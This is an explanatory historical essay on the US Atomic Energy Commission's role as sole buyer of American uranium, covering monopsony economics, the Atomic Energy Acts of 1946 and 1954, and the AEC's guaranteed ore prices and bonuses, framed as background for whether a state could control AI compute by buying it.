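# The Atomic Energy Commission as sole buyer of American uranium, and whether a state could control AI computing by buying it

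## Uranium's path from ore to bomb, and what a sole buyer can do

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme, including weapons, from 1947 to 1975. An entire uranium mining industry came into being to supply it. Private firms dug the ore and ran nearly all the mills that processed it, and the AEC bought the mills' output until the end of 1970. *Summary History of Domestic Uranium Procurement Under U.S. Atomic Energy Commission Contracts* (Albrethsen and McGinley, 1982) reports that at the end of 1946 just 55 men were working in the 15 mines of the Colorado Plateau, the high desert where Colorado, Utah, Arizona and New Mexico meet. By the end of 1970 the agency had bought about 349 million pounds of uranium oxide from domestic mills, for just under $3 billion.

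Economists call a market with only one buyer a monopsony. The American market for uranium concentrate, the oxide that mills sold by the pound, was a monopsony because the AEC was the only buyer. Private mills bought most of the ore, but at prices the AEC set.

The arrangement bears on whether a state could control AI compute by buying all or most of it, without owning the companies that make it. AI compute here means the specialised chips needed to train and run AI models, whether bought outright or rented as cloud capacity.

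### From rock to weapon

Uranium ore is mostly ordinary rock. Its grade is the percentage by weight of U3O8, the oxide that a mill extracts, so a short ton (2,000 pounds) of ore at 0.20 percent holds 4 pounds of U3O8. The ore that passed through the AEC's own buying stations averaged 0.31 percent, or 6.2 pounds to the ton. Some of the imported ore that supplied the first bombs was far richer. *Linking Legacies* (1997), the Department of Energy's account of the weapons complex and its waste, mentions pitchblende with up to 65 percent uranium oxide, or 1,300 pounds to the ton.

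Hauling 1,996 pounds of waste to sell 4 pounds of oxide makes sense only over short distances, so a mine needs a mill nearby. "If you have no mill, you have no market," a mining engineer told Time in 1957. The mill crushes the ore, treats it chemically and ships the concentrate, called yellowcake.

Yellowcake is still natural uranium, so only about 0.71 percent of its uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The 4 pounds from that ton of ore therefore contain about 11 grams of uranium-235. A refinery converts the concentrate either into uranium hexafluoride, the feed for an enrichment plant, or into metal for reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 until the uranium itself can be used in a weapon. The other route to a bomb is through a reactor, which turns some of the uranium-238 into plutonium that chemical plants then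 separate from the spent fuel.

The further along this chain, the more the state owned:

| Stage | Product | Who owned the facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Ore | Private firms and individuals |
| Milling | Concentrate (yellowcake) | Private firms, except for one AEC mill at Monticello, Utah |
| Refining | Uranium hexafluoride or metal | Private contractors at first; later also government plants at Fernald, Ohio, and Weldon Spring, Missouri |
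| Enrichment | Enriched uranium | The government, at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth |
| Reactors and chemical separation | Plutonium | The government, at Hanford and Savannah River |

The AEC had two small roles at the private end. It withdrew some public land and leased it to private miners, but according to the Department of Energy's *Uranium Leasing Program*, those leases had yielded little more than 1.2 million pounds of uranium by 1962, well under one percent of what the agency eventually bought. The AEC also bought about 3.4 million tons of ore, mostly in new districts that had no mill yet. It fed roughly a quarter of that to the Monticello mill and sold the rest to private mills. At 0.31 percent U3O8, the ore it bought held about 21 million pounds, equal to 6 percent of the concentrate the AEC purchased. The AEC never bought the great bulk of the ore, which came from the milling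 companies' own mines or from independent miners, whom the mills had to pay at least the AEC's published prices.

*Legal Aspects of the AEC Domestic Ore Purchase Program*, a 1958 note in the Michigan Law Review, describes the ore producer as dependent on the federal government as his sole market. That is right, though the dependence was usually indirect. A mill usually bought the ore, but the government was the mill's only customer and had set the minimum price the mill paid for ore.

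Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, ore and concentrate were "source material", which private persons could own, although they needed a licence to transfer it once it had been mined. Plutonium and enriched uranium were "fissionable material", which only the government could own. Montange (1986), in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*, traces the monopsony to the government's ownership of fissionable material. A company that wanted enriched uranium for a power reactor had to lease it from the AEC, so it had no reason to buy yellowcake.

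What happened when the law loosened gives his explanation some support. Mason (2017), in *The U.S. Market for Uranium*, calls the AEC the only legal purchaser until the mid-1960s, but that stretches the legal bar too far. Albrethsen and McGinley date its removal to May 1958, when the AEC allowed licensed private sales for peaceful uses. Nobody made one until 1966. For eight years, then, the agency remained the only buyer without a legal ban to keep others out. (The small number of power reactors must account for part of the delay.)

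### How a sole buyer gains by buying less

In the textbook account, a monopsonist, or sole buyer, lowers the price it pays by buying less. An ordinary buyer is too small to move the price, but a sole buyer faces the whole supply curve and has to offer a higher price to get more. If every seller receives the same price, the increase also goes to sellers who would have accepted the old one.

Take an invented market in which the price needed to bring out Q units is P = 4 + 0.5Q. The cheapest sellers will part with their goods for a little over 4, and each further unit requires a price 0.5 higher. Suppose every unit is worth 12 to the buyer. Total spending is price times quantity:

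P × Q = (4 + 0.5Q) × Q = 4Q + 0.5Q²

The extra cost per unit of buying slightly more is the derivative of that total, 4 + Q, which economists call marginal expenditure. LibreTexts' *Monopsony* gives the general formula as the price plus (dP/dQ) × Q, where the second term is the price increase paid to everyone already selling. Here the price is 4 + 0.5Q and the second term is another 0.5Q, so marginal expenditure rises twice as steeply as the price.

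A profit-seeking sole buyer stops buying when marginal expenditure reaches 12, the value of each unit to the buyer. That happens at 8 units, which sellers supply at a price of 8. Eight units at 8 cost 64 in total, and nine units at 8.50 cost 76.50. The ninth unit would therefore add 12.50 to the bill, which is more than it is worth. Of that, 8.50 pays for the unit itself, and 4 comes from paying 0.50 more for each of the other eight. Competing buyers would not hold back, because none of them bears the cost of that price increase on the other units. They would bid until the price reached 12 and buy 16 units.

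By halving its purchases to 8 units, the sole buyer gains 32, because it pays 4 less for each unit than the unit is worth. Sellers' earnings above cost fall from 64 to 16, a loss of 48. The buyer gains 32 of that, and the other 16 goes to nobody.

Holding back purchases lowers the price only if the supply curve slopes upward. If sellers could produce any amount at the same unit cost, the price would not fall at all. *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy* (Noll 2004) states the underlying condition: sellers must earn rents or excess profits, income beyond what it takes to keep them producing, or the buyer has nothing to extract. American uranium offered little to extract in 1947, when the industry was barely established and the Plateau had only 55 miners.

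### Why a state in need pays more

A government that lacks a material it considers vital starts from a quantity and asks what it will take to get it. The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 546* (1951) catch the agency doing this. Its chairman, Gordon Dean, thought it unrealistic to base policy entirely on how much uranium a given price would bring in. He was equally unwilling to pick an arbitrary tonnage and pursue it whatever the cost in dollars, men and materials. His answer was a floor, the amount that existing and authorised plants would need plus a small reserve, with more to be sought above it. The commissioners settled on a minimum of 6,000 tons of U3O8 a year by 1955, from all sources, foreign ones included. One of them, Thomas Murray, withheld his vote because he wanted 10,000. (A decade later American mills alone sold the AEC 17,646 tons in a single fiscal year.)

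If such a buyer needs 24 units in the invented market, the price has to rise to 16, for a total bill of 384. Marginal expenditure at that point is 28, although the seller of the last unit receives only 16. A profit-seeking buyer who valued a unit at 12 would not buy that many, but a state with idle enrichment plants might.

The buyer can also spend money to lower the supply curve. If public roads and geological surveys cut every seller's cost by 2 per unit, it could buy the same 24 units at a price of 14 and save 48. The roads and surveys would pay for themselves if they cost no more than that, even if the state cared only about its uranium bill. The AEC built roads, searched for ore and provided free assays.

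A sole buyer's power gives it another reason to be generous. Once a company has built a mill, it will keep running it at any price that covers day-to-day costs, even one that never repays the construction. A sole buyer could therefore wait until the mill was built and then cut its offer. Noll describes a version of this for makers of branded goods, in which a powerful buyer pushes the price down towards running costs, producers fail to recover their investment in their products, and fewer of them invest next time. A uranium mill with one possible customer was, if anything, more exposed. The AEC had to commit itself before anyone would build, and its early mill contracts ran for five years or more so that companies could write off their plants within the term.

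Paying everyone the price that the costliest supplier needs is expensive, though, and a sole buyer can avoid some of that expense by paying different sellers different prices. Noll points out that real monopsonists seldom post one price and wait. They negotiate contracts that fix both price and quantity. In the limiting case, the buyer obtains as much as a competitive market would supply while paying each seller only what it costs to produce. The effect in the invented market is large:

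| Buyer | Units | Price per unit | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing buyers | 16 | 12 | 192 |
| Sole buyer seeking profit, one price | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| State that needs 24 units, one price | 24 | 16 | 384 |
| State that needs 24 units, each at its own cost | 24 | 4 to 16, average 10 | 240 |

No buyer knows every seller's costs, but distance and ore quality partly indicate them and are easy to measure. Suppose two mines can each raise a ton of ore for $10, but one is next to the mill and the other has to spend $4 a ton on haulage. A flat price at the mill gate has to be $14 to attract both, so the buyer pays $28 for a ton from each. If the buyer instead pays $10 plus a haulage allowance, it gets the same two tons for $24. Paying by assay similarly adjusts the price for quality, so the buyer pays less for a ton that holds 2 pounds of oxide than for one that holds 8.

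The AEC used both devices, but only the haulage allowance follows the theory closely. Matching price strictly to cost would have meant paying more per pound for poor ore, because more of it has to be mined for each pound. Instead, the AEC paid premiums for rich ore. The resulting windfall for owners of good deposits makes little sense as a way to save money, but it makes sense as a reward for prospecting. Concentrate prices were closer to Noll's model, because the AEC negotiated them with each mill from estimated costs. Average prices by mill ranged from $7.49 to $15.01 a pound, and the overall average was $8.52.

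Noll's older example is Standard Oil, which held power over well owners because it controlled the pipelines and refineries their crude had to pass through. It paid very different prices from one oil field to the next. The AEC likewise owned the stage that everyone else's product had to reach. Noll warns that Standard's uneven prices almost certainly led to production in the wrong fields. A buyer that sets prices seller by seller can cause the same problem if it misjudges their costs.

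### Five things a buyer may control

Mulholland, Haring and Martin (1979), in *An Analysis of Competitive Structure in the Uranium Supply Industry*, a staff study for the Federal Trade Commission, credit the government, as sole purchaser, with a significant role in determining the industry's structure and performance. That is surely true, but it is too loose to carry over to another industry. "Control" covers at least five things, and a buyer can have some of them without the rest:

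- how much the industry produces
- who receives the product
- the price
- what the state knows about the industry
- the conditions in which people work

Uranium contracts covered the first four directly. They specified a mill's capacity in tons of ore a day and capped the amount the AEC had to buy each year. Until May 1958, they required the mill to deliver its entire output to the AEC, up to that cap. They fixed the price of concentrate and set a minimum price for ore. They also required companies to provide operating data, which the AEC compiled from monthly reports, so it could see the quantity and grade of ore entering each plant.

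A sole buyer does not control working conditions simply by buying. Uranium oxide from a well-ventilated mine is identical to oxide from a dusty one, and the dusty mine's oxide may cost less to produce. A buyer who wants clean air underground has to require it in the contract and send someone to check, or leave the matter to whoever has legal authority over the mine.

Even where the AEC plainly had control, that control could have come from something other than its purchases. A mill in 1955 sent its yellowcake to the AEC because its contract required it to, because it had no other customer, and because it would have needed a licence to ship to one. Any one of these reasons might have been enough.

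## The legal powers over uranium, 1942 to 1947

A statute of August 1946, a year after the first atomic bombs, required a mill to have a licence before it could ship yellowcake to anybody. The army's Manhattan Engineer District, the wartime organisation that built those bombs, had obtained the uranium for them without such a law, relying on secrecy, contracts and foreign ore.

### Wartime supply

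Chenoweth (1997), in *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau*, breaks down what the District acquired before the AEC took over at the start of 1947:

| Source | Pounds of U3O8 | Share | Cost per pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shinkolobwe mine, Belgian Congo | 13,966,000 | 74% | about $1.40 |
| Colorado Plateau | 2,698,000 | 14% | $0.77 |
| Eldorado mine, northern Canada | 2,274,000 | 12% | about $2.23 |

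That comes to nearly 9,500 tons. Albrethsen and McGinley put it at about 10,000, some 15 percent of it domestic.

The Colorado uranium was cheap because companies had already paid to mine the ore for radium and vanadium. The Plateau's main uranium mineral, carnotite, also contains vanadium, which toughens steel. Companies mined the deposits for radium from about 1910 to 1926 and for vanadium from 1936, and their mills left uranium in the waste. The District signed contracts with the two largest vanadium producers, U.S. Vanadium Corporation and Vanadium Corporation of America, and with Metals Reserve Company, a government body that was stockpiling vanadium for the war. The District bought some uranium-bearing sludge by the pound. It also paid U.S. Vanadium its costs plus a fixed fee to run plants at Uravan, Durango and Grand Junction that recovered uranium from old waste.

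At least one other buyer operated on the Plateau. Vitro Manufacturing Company had been collecting rich carnotite to make colours for ceramics, and the District bought its stockpile at Moab, Utah, for $71,880. The stockpile held about 52,000 pounds of oxide, less than 2 percent of what the District obtained from the Plateau.

Meanwhile the District wanted to know how much uranium was still in the ground. It hired Union Carbide, the parent of U.S. Vanadium, which set up a company called Union Mines to do the survey. Union Mines posed as an ordinary mining firm with an interest in tungsten, molybdenum and vanadium. Its geologists could not write the word "uranium" even in their secret reports, so they wrote "SOM" instead. They estimated that the better grades of Plateau ore held 16.5 million pounds of oxide, including ore whose existence they had only inferred. The District had already bought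 more than that from all its sources in about four years. (The estimate left out the mines of Vanadium Corporation of America, which refused entry to geologists it associated with its main competitor.)

Union Mines also acquired three properties for the government, at a cost of $276,000: a lease of 960 acres on Navajo land and two groups of holdings in Colorado. The District generally left other mines in private hands, and most of the activity stopped when the war ended. Five vanadium plants had run on the Plateau during the war. By the end of 1946 only one was still open, at half capacity, and the 55 remaining miners were producing practically no uranium.

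### What Congress took and what it left in private hands

Congress treated the two ends of the uranium chain very differently in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Section 5(a) gave the AEC ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium, including any produced later. Former owners were due compensation. The AEC could lend material for research, medicine or a licensed use, but it kept the title, and no borrower could have enough for a bomb. Under section 4, it also owned every plant that could make the material in quantity.

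The AEC therefore had no need to buy plutonium or outbid anyone for it. In section 5(b), Congress gave the AEC separate powers over "source material", including ore, and left the AEC to decide how to use them. Congress could instead have made all ore the AEC's property too.

The first paragraph of section 5(b) defined source material as uranium, thorium and anything else that the AEC, with the President's approval, found "peculiarly essential" to making fissionable material. Ore counted only if its concentration of these materials exceeded a threshold the AEC would set.

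Then came the licence. Without one, nobody could transfer source material, receive it or export it "after removal from its place of deposit in nature", except in quantities that the AEC thought unimportant. The rule bound the buyer as well as the seller. It did not reach the digging itself, so the owner of a deposit could mine it and pile up the ore without asking anyone. (The AEC later relied on the same words to argue that safety inside the mines was not its responsibility.)

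Congress told the AEC to set standards for granting these licences, and allowed those standards to aim at assuring "adequate source materials" for the agency's own production. The AEC could therefore refuse a rival buyer on the ground that it was short of uranium itself. Section 5(d) required it to refuse any transfer that it thought would harm the common defence and security.

The AEC had less power to find out what was in the ground. It could demand reports on who owned, extracted, refined or shipped source material, but not on material still in its natural place, or on quantities so small that the AEC thought the paperwork would discourage independent prospecting. A prospector who found a rich deposit could therefore keep quiet about it until he started mining it. Congress seems to have accepted knowing less about reserves in order to encourage prospecting.

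The fifth paragraph contained the buying power, and it was unusually broad. Congress "authorized and directed" the AEC to acquire source material, or land containing it, to whatever extent the AEC thought necessary. Four features of the paragraph mattered later:

- **Negotiation.** Federal agencies normally had to advertise for bids. The AEC could skip this by certifying that defence required it, or by showing that advertising was impracticable, and so could bargain with each mill separately.
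- **Advance payment.** It could pay part of the price before delivery.
- **Guaranteed prices.** It could promise a price for all source material delivered within a stated period. The ore price guarantees of 1948 used this power.
- **Compulsion.** It could requisition uranium or condemn land, paying just compensation.

Compulsion works only on things that already exist, though it looks like the strongest of these powers. The AEC could seize a heap of ore or a mine, but it would still have had to pay people to dig the next ton. Setting compensation would also have been awkward, because American courts usually start from market value, and in a market with one buyer that value is largely the price the buyer has been offering.

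Under the sixth paragraph, the AEC could inspect and investigate deposits without the owner's consent, but it needed that consent for exploratory operations such as drilling. Vanadium Corporation of America could no longer have kept government geologists out of its mines, although it could still have stopped them from drilling.

### Uranium under public land

The last paragraph came closest to giving the government outright ownership. Much of the Plateau was federal land, and under the Mining Law of 1872 a person who found a valuable mineral on such land could stake a claim, mine it and eventually obtain title. If that law applied to uranium, the government would be giving away ore that it then had to buy back.

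Five weeks after Hiroshima, President Truman's *Executive Order 9613* (1945) withdrew all public land with radioactive deposits from the mining laws. In March 1946, the White House's *Executive Order 9701* reopened the land but kept the uranium in it for the government.

Congress put a similar reservation into section 5(b)(7). Uranium in public land belonged to the United States, except where somebody already had a valid claim. A miner could still work the land as if there were no reservation, but any significant quantity of uranium he took out became the AEC's property. The AEC could demand delivery once a mill had separated the uranium from the ore. If it did not, the reservation lapsed. In December 1947, the White House's *Reservation of Source Material in Certain Lands Owned by the United States* extended these terms to land the government had acquired from other owners. Private persons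 could generally own source material, but until 1954 newly mined uranium from public land legally belonged to the AEC unless the AEC chose not to take it.

Under section 5(b)(7), when the AEC demanded delivery of uranium, it had to pay a fair sum, including profit, for finding, mining and processing it, but nothing for its value in the ground. Suppose a ton of ore would sell for $20, and the work of producing it cost $12, including a reasonable profit. The miner would get $12 and nothing for the other $8, which comes only from the deposit being a good one.

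Noll's sole buyer has to extract that $8 of rent by buying less or by haggling. Congress gave the AEC a statutory right to it, at least on public land. In the invented market, section 5(b)(7) implied that the AEC would pay about $240 for its 24 units instead of $384. The figure is approximate because the AEC could also pay for "discovery" and had discretion over how much that was worth. In practice the AEC did nearly the opposite, paying premiums for rich ore that left the owners of the best deposits with their windfall.

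Congress also barred people from benefiting from claims later staked on deposits they had learned of through confidential work on the bomb. This restricted Union Carbide, whose subsidiary had mapped the Plateau. Other prospectors gained little from the restriction because, as Chenoweth points out, the government kept the maps and reports secret until the late 1950s and early 1960s, when the boom was past its peak.

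The reservation also made mining titles uncertain. According to the *History of Public Land Law Development*, nobody ever settled whether finding uranium on public land could support a claim if the uranium belonged to the government, although one writer reported an unpublished departmental decision that it could not. There was also some indication that a miner whose title rested on a different mineral could take the uranium too. *Legal Aspects of Mineral Resources Exploitation*, a chapter of the same history, reports that claim jumpers consequently cited some other mineral and staked on top of existing uranium claims.

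Oil and gas leases also kept prospectors from claiming uranium land. The Interior Department did not allow mining claims on land under a federal oil and gas lease, and by one estimate such leases already covered as much as 75 percent of the available uranium land. In August 1953 Congress validated many of the claims staked on leased land before that year, but it kept the uranium reservation and applied it to those claims.

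### What Congress changed in 1954

A year later it gave the reservation up. In 1954 the U.S. Congress rewrote the whole statute, partly to let private companies build reactors, and the new chapter on source material differed from section 5(b) in several ways:

| Subject | 1946 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers after removal from the ground | Licence needed, exports included | Licence still needed, and now for imports too |
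| When the AEC had to refuse a licence | Harm to defence and security | Also harm to public health and safety |
| Exploring private land | Owner's consent needed for drilling | AEC could buy or condemn a right of entry |
| Uranium in public land | Reserved for the United States | No general reservation; earlier uranium claims made valid |
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | AEC property | Still government property |

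As Congress relaxed its control over the ore, it strengthened the AEC's power to look for it (third row). An owner who refused to allow drilling could now lose in a condemnation case.

The fourth row was the most controversial. The New Republic had asked in May 1954 why the country should "give away and then buy back what is already ours". The magazine had a point about the money, since the AEC was giving up a right to exclude the value of the ore in the ground from the price it paid. But the agency had shown no interest in using that right, and the reservation had left honest prospectors open to claim jumpers. Congress made earlier claims valid as if uranium had always been an ordinary mineral, and directed agencies to reissue titles without the reservation to owners who applied. A 1958 amendment to the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* released the old reservations, so owners no longer had to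 apply.

Private claims eventually supplied nearly all the uranium. *Legal Aspects of Mineral Resources Exploitation* reproduces unofficial figures from James Groves, a Colorado lawyer, for sales to the AEC up to the middle of 1966. He counted 141,679 tons of oxide from privately owned claims and 3,682 tons from land the AEC leased out. The leased land's share is less than 3 percent of the total, even though his figure for it is well above the Department of Energy's for the years to 1962.

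The licensing rules changed less than the land rules did. The AEC could now license source material for research, medicine, reactors or any other use it approved "as an aid to science or industry". Congress did not flatly prohibit private sales in either 1946 or 1954. The AEC prohibited them through its use of the licensing power, so it could lift the prohibition in May 1958 with a public statement.

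### Did control come from the licence or the money?

The AEC may have controlled uranium because the licence shut out every other buyer, and its purchases followed from that. Or it may have been the only customer with the money to buy large quantities, in which case the licence mostly confirmed what would have happened anyway.

The strongest case for the licence rests on foreign demand. In the late 1940s, hardly anyone in the United States except the government wanted uranium in bulk, but Britain and the Soviet Union wanted it for their own bomb programmes. If American mines had been free to export, they might have had a choice of governments to sell to, and the AEC might have had to match foreign offers. The licence prevented this. It cost the government almost nothing to impose, and it covered companies that had never signed a contract with the AEC. If Montange is right that the ban on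 owning enriched uranium left power companies with no use for yellowcake, the law also contributed to the lack of customers at home.

A licence requirement can stop a sale, but it cannot get uranium mined, which is one reason to think the AEC's money mattered. At the end of 1946 every power in section 5(b) was in law, and the Plateau had 55 miners. This is not a very clean test, because the AEC was only just taking over. It signed its first purchase contract in May 1947 and announced guaranteed prices in April 1948. Known private demand was also tiny. Vitro's entire stockpile for colouring ceramics would have supplied the wartime programme for about four days.

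Prospectors' behaviour also suggests that money mattered more than legal rights. Until August 1954, someone who staked a uranium claim on public land had a doubtful title and, on paper, no right to be paid for the value of the ore in the ground. People still staked claims in great numbers because the AEC was paying good prices. If legal rights had mattered most, prospectors should have waited for Congress to clear up the titles, but the rush was already at its height in 1954.

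The two readings would be easiest to separate in periods when the AEC had one kind of power without the other. Between August 1946 and April 1948 it had licensing power but offered no general price guarantee, and domestic output stayed small. This is evidence that the money explains how much uranium the industry produced, though not necessarily where the uranium went. The eight years after May 1958 are only a partial example of the opposite case. The AEC allowed private sales and nobody made one, but Congress did not let private companies own enriched uranium until 1964. Because the law still restricted that later stage for most of the period, the absence of private buyers does not show that the law had been irrelevant.

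The AEC's licensing files would be better evidence. If they show that the AEC refused licences to chemical companies or foreign governments with firm offers, then licensing was keeping real customers out. Finding no refusals would prove less, because few people apply for a licence they expect to be denied.

Foreign prices would be the most useful evidence of whether the export licence held American mills back. If other governments were paying clearly more than the AEC for similar concentrate in the same years, after allowing for freight, the mills had reason to export and the licence was stopping them. If the AEC was paying as much as anyone, the mills had little reason to sell abroad.

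## The guaranteed ore prices and bonuses, from 1948

On April 11, 1948, the AEC published three notices to miners, called Domestic Uranium Program Circulars, in the Federal Register, the government's official record of regulations. The AEC used the circulars to set out which ores it would buy, what it would pay and how long the offer would last. By the middle of 1951 it had issued six.

| Circular | In force | What the AEC offered |
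|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 1948 to April 1958 | $3.50 a pound for the recoverable oxide in ore of at least 10 percent, less the cost of refining; not open to Plateau ore |
| 2 | April 1948 to April 1958 | A $10,000 bonus for 20 tons of ore at 20 percent or better, from a place nobody had worked for uranium |
| 3 | April 1948 to April 1951 | Minimum prices for Plateau ore at Monticello, with 31 cents a pound for vanadium oxide |
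| 4 | June 1948 to June 1949 | Allowances for haulage and mine development |
| 5 | February 1949 to March 1962, revised March 1951 | Circulars 3 and 4 combined, with higher prices and premiums for rich ore |
| 6 | 1951 to March 1960 | A bonus on the first 10,000 pounds of oxide from a new mine |

Sources disagree on two of the dates. A 1966 court opinion dates Circular 1 to August 1948, but the findings of fact attached to the opinion give April. Albrethsen and McGinley date Circular 6 to June 29, 1951, but the Atomic Energy Commission (1952), in its report to Congress on the second half of 1951, dated the bonus from March 1.

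### A guarantee for ore that hardly existed

To qualify for a guaranteed price, ore had to contain at least 200 pounds of oxide per ton outside the Plateau, but only 2 pounds per ton on it.

Scott and Heppenstall (1958) knew of no official reason for the gap. In *Atomic Energy*, their Michigan Law Review note on the ore purchase program, they guessed that the AEC had a fair idea of what the Plateau held and needed a realistic price to get it mined. Elsewhere, they reasoned, nobody knew what prospectors would find, and a guarantee with a very high floor could still send people out looking while leaving the AEC free to negotiate most of its purchases individually.

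The AEC had given a reason in August 1950, when Jesse Johnson, the head of its raw materials division, told a mining congress in Salt Lake City that it had designed Circular 1 for pitchblende, the rich ore, like Shinkolobwe's, that had supplied most of the world's uranium. Apart from the Plateau deposits, he said, the AEC had little basis for predicting what Americans would find. By the time of the speech, he expected most domestic ores to need their own price schedules. Johnson's account fits with the guess about bargaining, but it makes the 10 percent floor look more like a poor forecast than a negotiating device.

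Scott and Heppenstall note that Hidden Splendor, one of the richest American mines, had ore of only 0.4 percent. They also report that nobody had found ore good enough for Circular 1 or claimed the $10,000 bonus. Albrethsen and McGinley say that the AEC paid the bonus once. They had the agency's records, and the law review note appeared while the offer was still open, so the later account is probably right. If it is, at least one deposit did pass the 10 percent mark. (The bonus was never very large beside the price. Twenty tons at 20 percent hold 8,000 pounds of oxide, so it came to $1.25 a pound at most.)

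Circular 5 was the most important price list. Under Circular 3, the AEC did not have to buy more than 5,000 tons a year from any one seller, and Circular 5 dropped that limit. The price guarantee first ran to June 1954. In August 1950 the AEC was considering an extension to March 1958, and the March 1951 revision extended the guarantee to March 1962, so a miner who opened a deposit that spring had eleven years of known prices.

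Circular 5 formally covered only "carnotite-type or roscoelite-type" ores that miners delivered to Monticello. (Roscoelite is a mica that contains vanadium.) In practice, the AEC used the circular's uranium prices almost everywhere, paying them at its other buying stations and making them the minimum that private mills had to pay. The main exception was North Dakota, where the uranium was in lignite, a soft coal.

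### What a ton of ore earned

Miners could learn the prices from a newspaper as well as from the Federal Register. Bryant reprinted the February 1949 schedule in a Utah newspaper, including the rule against lumps more than twelve inches across.

A seller brought at least ten tons of ore to Monticello at his own expense. The American Smelting & Refining Company, the AEC's purchasing agent until 1956, weighed and sampled it there. A sole buyer that also does the measuring could easily cheat, but the AEC's sampling rules gave the seller some protection. The agent divided each final sample into four parts, one for the seller, one for the AEC and two in reserve. If the two sides' assays disagreed, an umpire tested a reserve sample, and the side whose assay was further from the umpire's result paid the umpire's fee.

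The payment in the 1949 schedule had five parts:

- **Base price:** 50 cents a pound of oxide at 0.10 percent, rising to $1.50 at 0.15 percent and $2.00 at 0.20 percent or better
- **Grade premium:** 25 cents for each pound above 4 in a ton, and another 25 cents for each pound above 10
- **Development allowance:** 50 cents a pound
- **Haulage allowance:** 6 cents per ton for each mile, up to 100 miles
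- **Vanadium:** 31 cents a pound of vanadium oxide, on up to ten pounds for every pound of uranium oxide

Take a mine 40 miles from Monticello whose ore holds 20 pounds of vanadium oxide to the ton. At 0.20 percent uranium oxide, a ton contains 4 pounds. The base price comes to 4 × $2.00 = $8.00, and there is no grade premium because the ore does not exceed 4 pounds. The development allowance adds 4 × $0.50 = $2.00, haulage adds 40 × $0.06 = $2.40 and vanadium adds 20 × $0.31 = $6.20, for a total of $18.60. The table compares that ton with one half as rich and one twice as rich, from the same distance and with the same vanadium:

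| | 0.10% ore | 0.20% ore | 0.40% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium oxide in the ton | 2 lb | 4 lb | 8 lb |
| Base price | $1.00 | $8.00 | $16.00 |
| Grade premium | none | none | $1.00 |
| Development allowance | $1.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Haulage allowance | $2.40 | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Vanadium | $6.20 | $6.20 | $6.20 |
| **Total** | **$10.60** | **$18.60** | **$29.60** |
| Payment for uranium alone, per pound | $1.00 | $2.50 | $2.63 |

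The last row leaves out haulage and vanadium. The owner of the poorest ore got more than half his revenue from vanadium.

Doubling the ore's grade from 0.10 to 0.20 percent multiplied the payment for its uranium by five, from $2 to $10 a ton, but doubling it again to 0.40 percent only slightly more than doubled the payment, to $21. A miner therefore gained most by getting his ore up to 0.20 percent. He could sort out waste rock, leave the poorest seams in the ground, or mix poor ore with richer ore. A ton at 0.10 percent and a ton at 0.30 percent, sold separately, earned $2.00 and $15.50 for their uranium, or $17.50 in total. The same ore mixed into two tons at 0.20 percent earned $20.00.

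The low price for poor ore made sense because a mill spends roughly as much on crushing and treating a ton of poor ore as a ton of good ore, but gets fewer pounds of oxide from it. If milling cost $8 a ton and no uranium was lost in the mill, the total cost per pound, including the payment for uranium, would be $5.00 from 0.10 percent ore, $4.50 from 0.20 percent ore and about $3.63 from 0.40 percent ore. The AEC paid owners of rich deposits a windfall, but their uranium was still the cheapest it could get.

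The Commission paid nothing for ore below 0.10 percent and kept it as "liquidated damages" for weighing and testing. Scott and Heppenstall expected a court to strike this clause down. Testing a load costs about the same whether it assays 0.09 percent or 0.01 percent, but a miner loses much more by forfeiting the richer load. They also thought it inconsistent to refuse to pay for ore as worthless and then keep it as compensation. The clause did give miners good reason to have their ore tested before hiring a truck.

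Under Circular 5, the AEC also refused ore with more than 6 percent lime, or with more than three parts lime to one part vanadium oxide, because the existing mills had trouble treating it. Miners later went to court over lime more than once.

In March 1951 the AEC raised the base price to $1.50 a pound at 0.10 percent and $3.50 at 0.20 percent or better. It also tripled the premium on pounds above the fourth, to 75 cents. The three tons in the example would now have earned $12.60, $24.60 and $43.60. The development allowance stayed at 50 cents. Under the 1949 terms, sellers who took it agreed to spend the money on exploring or developing their own properties, and those who delivered more than 1,000 tons a year had to prove they had done so. The AEC dropped those requirements in 1951, which left the allowance as little more than an addition to the price.

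### The bonus for new mines

Under Circular 6, the AEC paid a bonus on the first 10,000 pounds of oxide from a property, rising from $1.50 a pound for 0.10 percent ore to $3.50 a pound for ore of 0.20 percent or better. These rates equaled the new base prices, so a new mine earned the base price twice on those pounds. A ton of 0.20 percent ore earned a new mine $38.60 and an established one $24.60. The bonus on such ore lasted for 2,500 tons and was worth $35,000. A new mine with 0.10 percent ore had to dig 5,000 tons to collect its maximum bonus of $15,000.

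The AEC varied the price by a mine's age, which is much easier to observe than its costs. An extra $3.50 a pound for every mine would also have gone to those already in production, most of which would have kept operating without it.

By the end of November 1951 the AEC had paid more than $200,000 in bonuses, according to its report to Congress. Even if every miner earned the top rate, that sum covered at least 57,000 pounds of oxide from new properties in nine months. The bonus was due to end in February 1957, but in May 1956 the agency extended it to March 1960. The AEC said the bonus had kept some marginal small mines going for long periods, and that a few had become profitable.

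### Buying stations, drilling and roads

A guaranteed price was of little use to a miner with nowhere to sell his ore. After Monticello, the AEC opened a second buying station in 1950 at Marysvale, Utah, where prospectors had found uranium in minerals other than carnotite. By the end of 1956 it had added nine more, as far away as South Dakota and Wyoming. A station gave a new district a market while the AEC worked out whether the ore could support a mill. When a company built one, the AEC closed the station and sold the stockpile to the mill. Johnson told the miners in Salt Lake City that the AEC did not guarantee that a mill would be built, and that it preferred to leave mills to private industry.

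The government also helped people find ore. Anyone could send a sample to the AEC, the Geological Survey or the Bureau of Mines for a free test. The AEC told Congress in the same report that the government's 45-cent handbook, *Prospecting for Uranium*, had sold more than 76,000 copies by January 1952. The AEC also published maps of unusual radiation readings from aerial surveys.

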